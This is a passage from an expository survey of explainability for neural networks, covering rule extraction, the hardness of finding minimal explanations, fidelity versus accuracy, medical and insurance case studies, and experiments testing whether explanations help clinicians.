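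For comparison, Corbett-Clark extracted 2,000 rules of each shape before looking for the best pair of city-block rules. On the heart data, 2,000 boxes covered 27 per cent of the patients and 2,000 diamonds covered 99 per cent. This strongly supports the geometric argument. The cost of shortening the list of diamonds was moderate, as the coverage of artificial patients shows:

| City-block rules | Heart disease | Diabetes | Breast cancer |
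|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 95% | 88% |
| 15 | 89% | 94% | 87% |
| 6 | 85% | 93% | 83% |
| 4 | 82% | 91% | 81% |
| 2 | 75% | 87% | 74% |

However, these problems suited diamonds. The heart network had only one hidden unit, so its boundary was exactly flat, and a single weighted sum of its inputs would have reproduced every conclusion. The diabetes network's five hidden units had almost identical weights, which made its boundary nearly flat. Only the breast cancer network had a clearly curved boundary, and its two rules covered the smallest share of real patients.

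The method also takes more computing time as networks grow, because the program must consider every combination of segments. The heart network, with one hidden unit, had 22 combinations, while the diabetes and breast cancer networks, with five hidden units each, had 16,807 and 39,200. Corbett-Clark suspected that the computing time grew exponentially with the number of hidden units.

### Why age counted against heart disease

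The prototype for heart disease is 17 years old or younger, and the prototype for its absence is 89 or older. Being older therefore makes the "heart disease" rule less likely to apply, the opposite of what a doctor would expect. Corbett-Clark noted that correlations between the measurements, or chance in a sample of 270 patients, might explain this.

A plausible reason the rule counts greater age as evidence against disease is that maximum heart rate normally falls with age. The rule treats a low maximum as evidence of disease, but a rate of 109 is more unusual at 40 than at 70, and the line for age could correct for this. If so, the network has not learned that age protects the heart, and a doctor who reads that line by itself will misunderstand it.

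The effect is fairly small. The difference between the youngest patient in the data, aged 29, and the oldest, aged 77, is 0.15 out of the total of 1 that the rule allows. But the developers would not have found the effect from the network's accuracy, and the rule gave them something specific to investigate.

The prototypes are not typical patients. Nobody in the data was 17, and the prototype for "no heart disease" has −1 visible vessels, which is impossible. This happens because a rule can cover more patients when its prototype is further from the boundary. An explanation that a patient "resembles the prototype" could therefore compare them with someone who could not exist.

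### The difficulty of finding the shortest explanation

For geometric reasons, a short, complete and faithful list of boxes may not exist. Even when a short explanation exists, finding it can take too long.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, cites a 1996 result by Mostefa Golea that in many cases both extracting rules from a trained network and learning them directly from data are NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The worst-case running time of every known method grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

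Later results concern explanations of a single decision. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient set, meaning the fewest inputs whose values guarantee the decision, is NP-hard even for a decision tree and harder still for a neural network. For a network, the program must search for a small set of inputs and, for each candidate set, check that no values of the other inputs change the conclusion. Each additional input doubles the number of possible sets.

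Finding the smallest change to a record that would reverse the decision is easier. A fast method exists for decision trees, but the problem is NP-hard for networks. Finding the smallest sufficient set is still hard for networks even if the set only has to be probably sufficient.

Even a finished rule can be hard to check. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that people can often evaluate even a rather small network only one input at a time. But a rule covers every input that meets its conditions, and proving that the network follows it for all of them is NP-hard in general.

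*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the difficulty to interactions between inputs. In an additive network, each input contributes separately to the total, so discarding the least important inputs first, as Levey's program did, gives the smallest sufficient set, and the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

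Gallant's units were additive in this sense. In the supercilliosis example, the total was 0.4. Not knowing about the patient's feet could not lower it, because their state was already the least favourable. Not knowing about the red ears could lower it by 1.6, and not knowing about the hair loss by 7.2. The smallest sufficient set was therefore hair loss and no red ears, the same two conditions the program printed.

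Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes as hard as for general networks once a network contains interactions, even if each interaction involves no more than a fixed number of inputs. One of their solutions is to ask for a stronger guarantee that is easier to check. Consider a network that adds two parts:

| Second input | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
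| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The first and third inputs are known and the second is not. The total is 1 whatever the value of the second input, so the known inputs are sufficient for a positive conclusion. The stronger test takes the worst value of each part separately, which gives −2 − 2 = −4, so it also requires the second input. The resulting explanation is always correct but may be longer than necessary. Levey's bounds had the same weakness.

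On nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues' methods gave much smaller explanations than the usual procedure of removing one input at a time, and were often faster. The researchers used networks with limited interactions, which were more accurate than purely additive ones.

Hardness results describe how the computation grows in the worst case, so they do not rule out good explanations of a particular small network. Even for a network the size of Vaughn's, a bounding method might handle most patients' cases quickly.

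### Fidelity against accuracy

Fidelity can also conflict with accuracy, a problem that Zhou called the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and that unlimited computing time would not remove. If a network misclassifies a patient, extracted rules that give the correct diagnosis are more accurate than rules that repeat the mistake, but less faithful to the network. Rules with perfect fidelity have exactly the same accuracy as the network.

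The conflict grows with the network's error rate. Corbett-Clark's breast cancer network misclassified 15 of 699 samples, so its rules could gain very little accuracy by correcting its errors. The diabetes network misclassified 65 of 332 test patients, so its rules could gain much more accuracy by correcting it, but they would be less faithful to it.

For heart disease, TREPAN's trees disagreed with the networks on 5.9 per cent of patients and were 2.7 percentage points less accurate. Because there were only two classes, either the tree or the network had to be right whenever they disagreed. The trees therefore introduced mistakes on about 4.3 per cent of patients and corrected the networks on about 1.6 per cent.

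Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two goals. If they want an accurate and readable classifier and use the network only to produce it, the rules' fidelity to the network is irrelevant. If they want to understand the network itself, the rules' accuracy is irrelevant, and rules more accurate than the network are undesirable because they do not show how the network works.

This distinction is right, and it affects what some of the earlier results show. Setiono's rules for breast cancer and Hayashi's for liver disease were assessed mainly by their accuracy, so they are better evidence that networks can yield readable classifiers than that the rules explain the networks. A doctor who receives a network's diagnosis needs rules that explain the network.

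### When a partial explanation is enough

The conflict is most severe when the rules must describe a whole network. A doctor with one patient needs only one rule that covers that patient, and such a rule exists unless the patient is exactly on the decision boundary. Gallant's and Levey's programs searched for such rules. But near the boundary, the rule may contain almost the whole record, as in Levey's loan example, where it used ten of the eleven known facts.

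Developers looking for faults can also learn a lot from a partial list of rules. Two rules covering 91 per cent of the heart patients were enough to reveal the strange effect of age. But a partial list is inadequate for people with a right to an explanation. Borderline applicants are the most likely to be left without a rule, and they may also have the best reason to dispute the decision.

Approximate rules can increase coverage. Corbett-Clark repeated the diabetes experiment with rules that could cross the boundary slightly, so that a patient with an estimated probability of diabetes between 0.4 and 0.6 could fall under either rule. Two rules then covered 309 of the 332 test patients instead of 287, but contradicted the network on 11 of them. For heart disease, with a wider margin of 0.3 to 0.7, coverage rose from 245 to 261 of 270 patients, and the rules contradicted the network on three.

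A program could hide these contradictions, since it has the network's answer for each patient and can withhold any rule that contradicts it. In the diabetes data, this would leave 298 patients with a rule that matches the network's conclusion, 11 more than the strict method covered. But the rule would no longer guarantee that conclusion, because another patient could meet the same conditions and get the opposite answer from the network. A doctor could therefore use the rule as a summary of what usually happens, but not as proof that the listed facts settled the diagnosis.

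## How the explanations were tested and whether they helped users

Researchers can test an explanation in three ways. Experts can judge whether it makes sense, which tests its plausibility. A program can check it against the network, which tests its faithfulness, called fidelity when the explanation is a set of rules. A rule that usually agrees with the network may be good enough for some purposes but dangerous for others. Finally, an experiment can measure whether people who see the explanation make better decisions than people who see only the network's conclusion.

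An explanation can pass one test and fail another. Consider the patient in the invented network example, who has both A and C. The explanation "because of A" may be plausible, but it is not faithful. "A and C together" is faithful but may not change the doctor's decision.

### What the early projects measured

Most of the early medical and insurance projects tested their explanations against expert opinion or something close to it. Saito and Nakano compared their relation factors, which measured each symptom's effect on the network's output, with doctors' knowledge of headaches. Vaughn and colleagues compared their life-assurance network's rules with the training data and judged that the network had learned sensibly. This is a weaker test than asking underwriters, because the data record what past underwriters decided but not why, so a rule can match every decision and still give a reason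 that no underwriter would accept.

Wall and colleagues tested their bronchiolitis rules against a doctor's opinion and the networks' answers. The doctor could judge whether the rules were good reasons for admitting or discharging a child, but could not tell from a rule whether the network used it. Craven and Shavlik, Towell and Shavlik, and Corbett-Clark concentrated on agreement with the network.

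The published accounts of these projects describe no experiment in which doctors or underwriters made decisions with and without the explanations. Walsh and Cunningham set out to evaluate usefulness, but their advisory system used stored cases rather than a neural network. The back-pain project came closest to such an experiment, since its explanations led specialists to reread some patients' records and change the diagnoses. But nobody reread the same records without the explanations, so some of the errors might have been found simply because an expert read the file again.

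### How a sensible explanation can hide a fault

Suppose a network diagnoses an infection from two inputs, fever and whether the record came from a specialist clinic:

output = s(3 · fever + 3 · clinic − 2)

The clinic a patient attends has no medical bearing on the infection. The network uses it because most of the clinic's patients in the training data happened to be infected. For a clinic patient with a fever, the output is s(4) = 0.982. "Because of the fever" is a plausible explanation, and fever is a sufficient set, since it gives s(1) = 0.731 on its own. But a clinic patient without a fever also gets 0.731, so the network diagnoses an infection in someone with no sign of one. A doctor would find the clinic the most ridiculous part of an explanation, but a developer would discover this error only if the explanation mentioned it.

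Saito and Nakano's rule search considered only combinations of symptoms that made medical sense. This restriction excluded impossible patients, but if the network had learned a senseless combination, the program would never have printed it, and every rule it did print could still have looked reasonable.

In 1999, Huo and colleagues found that a network for classifying lesions on mammograms relied heavily on a single image feature. This odd finding led them to combine the network with a simple rule, which improved its performance.

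An implausible explanation can come from a fault in the network, an error in the patient's record, or an explanation method that misrepresents the calculation. It may also reflect a real relationship that doctors don't know about. Dybowski and Gant list this last possibility as an advantage of interpretable models, because such a relationship can open up new research. A developer can narrow down the cause by changing the suspicious input and running the network again. If the output hardly changes, the explanation method is probably at fault, although changing one input can miss an effect that several inputs share. If the output does change, the next step is to check whether the relationship holds for new patients.

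Expert approval is a risky way to choose between explanation methods, because a method that leaves out strange inputs will tend to get better ratings than one that reports them.

### The argument over black boxes in medicine

Hart and Wyatt raised the black-box problem in 1990, when researchers were trying neural networks on problems such as chest pain. Doctors' causal models of chest pain were incomplete, which was a reason to learn from data instead but also gave doctors less to check an explanation against. Wyatt returned to the criticism in 1995.

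Critics objected that a neural network's output was unacceptable because non-specialists could not follow how the network reached it. Dybowski and Gant replied that testing and monitoring could be enough, as for other statistical models. Dybowski acknowledged, however, that some clinicians would not use a model they could not interpret, even if it was highly accurate, and he saw rule extraction as a response to them.

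Doctors are also black boxes to some extent. Experienced pathologists and radiologists recognise important features of an image at once, but many cannot explain how, and the explanations they give may be rationalisations. Patients still have some protection, because doctors pass examinations and professional bodies monitor their competence. In English law, a doctor accused of negligence can also point to a responsible body of medical opinion that supports what they did. A court would have no similar group with which to compare a network built for one task, and around 2001 no professional body was responsible for supervising such networks. An explanation could partly fill this gap by giving other doctors a reason they could assess.

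The need for an explanation also depended on what the network did. PAPNET, a commercial system for cervical screening, used two networks to search a smear for signs of cancer. It photographed the most abnormal-looking cells and recorded their positions on the slide. It did not explain why it had chosen a cell, but it left the interpretation to a pathologist, who could look at the cell and decide. Studies found that PAPNET was at least as effective as manual screening. Its disappearance from the market had little to do with explanation. Its fees were high, its marketing angered American pathologists by allegedly implying that their staff missed cancers, and the company went into liquidation.

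Pathologists could use the photographs to catch false alarms, but could not use them to find abnormal cells that the networks had failed to select. Other networks gave doctors nothing to inspect. Dybowski and colleagues had built one that predicted which critically ill patients would die, to study the factors behind a poor outcome. If a hospital used such a prediction to decide who should receive treatment, a doctor could not check it by inspection, because the predicted death had not happened.

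Dybowski describes a compromise from Goodman and Harrell, who compared a network with a simpler statistical model and kept the simpler one unless the difference in performance was statistically significant. They illustrated this with data on coronary bypass operations. The approach avoids accepting an opaque model for no benefit, but with few patients, a network can be usefully better without the difference being statistically significant.

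The argument for relying on tested accuracy was sound in principle, but it assumed the networks had been tested, and Paulo Lisboa's 2002 review of medical neural networks found that few had reached clinical trials. Accuracy on stored records does not show that a network benefits patients. If doctors already choose the right drug, for example, even a perfect diagnosis from a network cannot improve the choice. Few researchers had tested whether the networks helped doctors, let alone whether the explanations did.

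### How an insurer used readable rules

In December 2002, a General Electric insurance business (spun off as Genworth Financial in 2004) began using a rule-based system to assess applications for long-term care insurance, which covers costs such as nursing at home. The business's decision process had to be transparent for legal reasons, so it avoided the black-box problem by using rules rather than a neural network to make decisions.

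Staff first typed the details of each paper application into web forms. A rules engine then worked out the applicant's premium class:

1. For each class, it scored measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol from 0 to 1, according to how well they met the limits for that class.
2. It combined the scores, for example by taking the lowest. If the lowest score was 0.8, the applicant's score for the class was 0.8.
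3. It went through the classes from best to worst and chose the first whose threshold the applicant met.

Separate engines dealt with conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. If the engines chose different classes, the class with the highest premium applied. Any engine could also send the case to a human underwriter.

The developers designed a screen to explain the engines' results to underwriters. It showed each engine's recommended class and the rules that produced it. The underwriter could open the written guideline behind a rule, or the page of the applicant's documents that had triggered it. In one example, the engine for osteoarthritis referred the case because the applicant's doctor had discussed joint replacement. The underwriter could see from the screen that they needed to find out how serious the need for surgery was.

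As in MYCIN, the explanation was faithful because it showed the rules that the program had used. The link to the guideline partly supplied the justification that Clancey had found missing from MYCIN. To keep the reasoning readable, the developers also allowed chains of at most two rules, with the second using the result of the first. The exact limits used to classify applicants were harder to justify. Expert underwriters proposed them, but an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variations and keeps the most successful, then adjusted them to reduce the cost of misclassifying applicants. If an applicant just missed a limit, the reason for its exact value might be that it had worked best on past cases.

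The company looked for errors by checking decisions rather than by relying on the explanations. Underwriters checked every automated decision at first. After about a month of correct results, they checked 25 per cent, then 10 per cent and eventually about 5 per cent. For a related life-insurance product, the company also built four statistical models, one of them a neural network, and combined their answers to review the engine's decisions. It could then send cases that looked controversial or unusual to a person. The neural network needed no explanation because its output only prompted a closer look at decisions made by readable rules.

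By 2004, the system was deciding 19 per cent of applications without an underwriter, with nearly 100 per cent accuracy. These were the easier cases, because the engines referred anything they could not settle to underwriters. The explanation screen was meant for the rest, which underwriters had previously started from scratch even when six engines had proposed a class and only one had requested a review. The screen was still a prototype when the company's developers described it, and they gave no figures on whether it made underwriters faster or more accurate.

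### Testing faithfulness on spinal scans

Today's medical networks often work directly on images, and their explanations are usually heat maps that mark the areas that most influenced the output. A common test is to delete the marked areas and see whether the network's confidence score drops.

In 2026, Oyebanji, AlKafri and colleagues, in *An explainable deep learning method for diagnosing lumbar spine disorders*, applied this test to two networks that read magnetic resonance (MRI) scans of the lower back. One network sorts scans into five grades of clinical importance, from none to severe. The other detects stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that can press on nerves. The researchers produced heat maps with SHAP, LIME and two methods designed for networks:

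- Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from one of the network's last layers and weights them by how strongly they affect the chosen class.
- Integrated Gradients changes a blank image into the scan in small steps, measures each pixel's influence on the output at every step, and averages the results.

In the deletion test, a program removes the highest-ranked pixels first, a few at a time, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the ranking is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. The insertion test starts with a blurred or uniform image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Confidence should then rise quickly, so a larger area indicates a better ranking.

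The same tests work on the invented network. For the patient with A, B and C, the output is 0.953 at the start and 0.081 once all three findings are gone. The area is the average height of the curve between those points:

| Ranking | Output after one removal | After two removals | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.557 | 0.249 | 0.441 | 0.536 |
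| A, C, B | 0.557 | 0.249 | 0.441 | 0.441 |
| C, A, B | 0.842 | 0.249 | 0.536 | 0.441 |

The ranking A, B, C has the best score on both tests. It ties with A, C, B on deletion, because after removing A, the program gets the same output whether it removes B or C next. It scores higher than A, C, B on insertion, because A and B reinforce each other when the program restores them one after the other.

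Oyebanji and colleagues averaged the areas over ten scans for each network:

| Method | Clinical importance: deletion | Clinical importance: insertion | Stenosis: deletion | Stenosis: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.216 | 0.919 | 0.432 | 0.887 |
| LIME | 0.283 | 0.803 | 0.667 | 0.875 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.308 | 0.805 | 0.464 | 0.883 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.458 | 0.670 | 0.784 | 0.857 |

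SHAP came first and Grad-CAM last in all four columns, which is some evidence of a real difference between them. Ten scans are too few to establish the smaller differences, such as the 0.005 gap between SHAP and Integrated Gradients for inserting pixels in the stenosis network.

The tests also use only the pixels' order of importance, not the size of the differences between them. A heat map that makes one area look ten times as important as another gets the same score as a map that makes them look almost equal, as long as the order is the same. For the same reason, the tests could not distinguish between the two possible bar graphs for the patient with A, B and C, which differ only in the lengths of the bars.

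Deleting pixels creates images that no scanner would produce, much as changing one input could create an impossible patient. The network's confidence may then fall because it has lost important evidence or because the image is unrealistic. Oyebanji and colleagues also tracked confidence in the correct diagnosis, even when the network had made a different one. In those cases, the test measures how well the map explains a diagnosis the network did not make, although a faithful explanation matters most when the network is wrong.

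A perfect score would show that the explanation identified the inputs the network relied on, but not that those inputs were good reasons for its output. For the infection network, a faithful method would rank the clinic as highly as the fever, and removing both would lower the output as the test requires. The explanation would therefore pass, even though the network should not rely on the clinic.

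Oyebanji and colleagues address this partly by looking at the maps. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients consistently marked relevant anatomy, such as the spinal canal and the lower vertebrae. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both networks first crop the scan to the area around the canal and the lowest discs, removing almost two-thirds of the image, so they could hardly have relied on anything far from the spine.

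The networks' accuracy is also uncertain. Both scored about 97 per cent on test scans, but the stenosis network scored 88 per cent on 40 scans from another collection. The researchers had turned fewer than 500 original scans into thousands by making slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copies, and they describe this step before the division into training and test sets. If they worked in that order, copies of the same patient's scan could have been in both sets, making the test too easy.

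They tested the explanations against the networks in far more detail than Saito and Nakano or Vaughn did, but left a formal evaluation with radiologists to future work. So their study also does not show whether a doctor would make better decisions with the maps.

### What clinicians did when the model was wrong

Measuring the effect on decisions is hard because an explanation can raise accuracy merely by being persuasive. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, a network is right about 80 of 100 patients, and doctors accept 80 per cent of both its right and wrong conclusions. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates to 90 per cent, doctors will accept eight more correct diagnoses and two more incorrect ones. Their accuracy rises by six percentage points, although the explanation has not helped them recognise the network's mistakes, and a more confident tone might have had the same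 effect. A useful experiment therefore has to include wrong conclusions, with the results for these reported separately.

Jabbour and colleagues ran such an experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients, they also saw an AI model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to see explanations too, shown as heat maps on the X-rays.

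Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heat maps for these models highlighted areas that had little to do with the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician had a chance to notice the fault.

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

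| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat-map explanations made little difference in either case. With the biased model, they recovered only about two of the eleven points that the clinicians had lost, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. The experiment directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model, but the participants were judging written cases rather than treating patients, so the size of the effects might differ in a hospital.

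The result shows that an implausible explanation is of limited use. A developer who sees a heat map highlighting the wrong part of an X-ray can inspect the model to find the cause, but a clinician has to notice that the map is odd, conclude that the model is wrong about this patient, and then reach the right diagnosis without the model's help.

The form of the explanation may affect how often people notice the system's errors. Typical examples helped in Ford and Keane's experiment with handwritten digits, but the participants did not know the script. A radiologist already knows what a normal spine looks like, so may gain less from typical examples.
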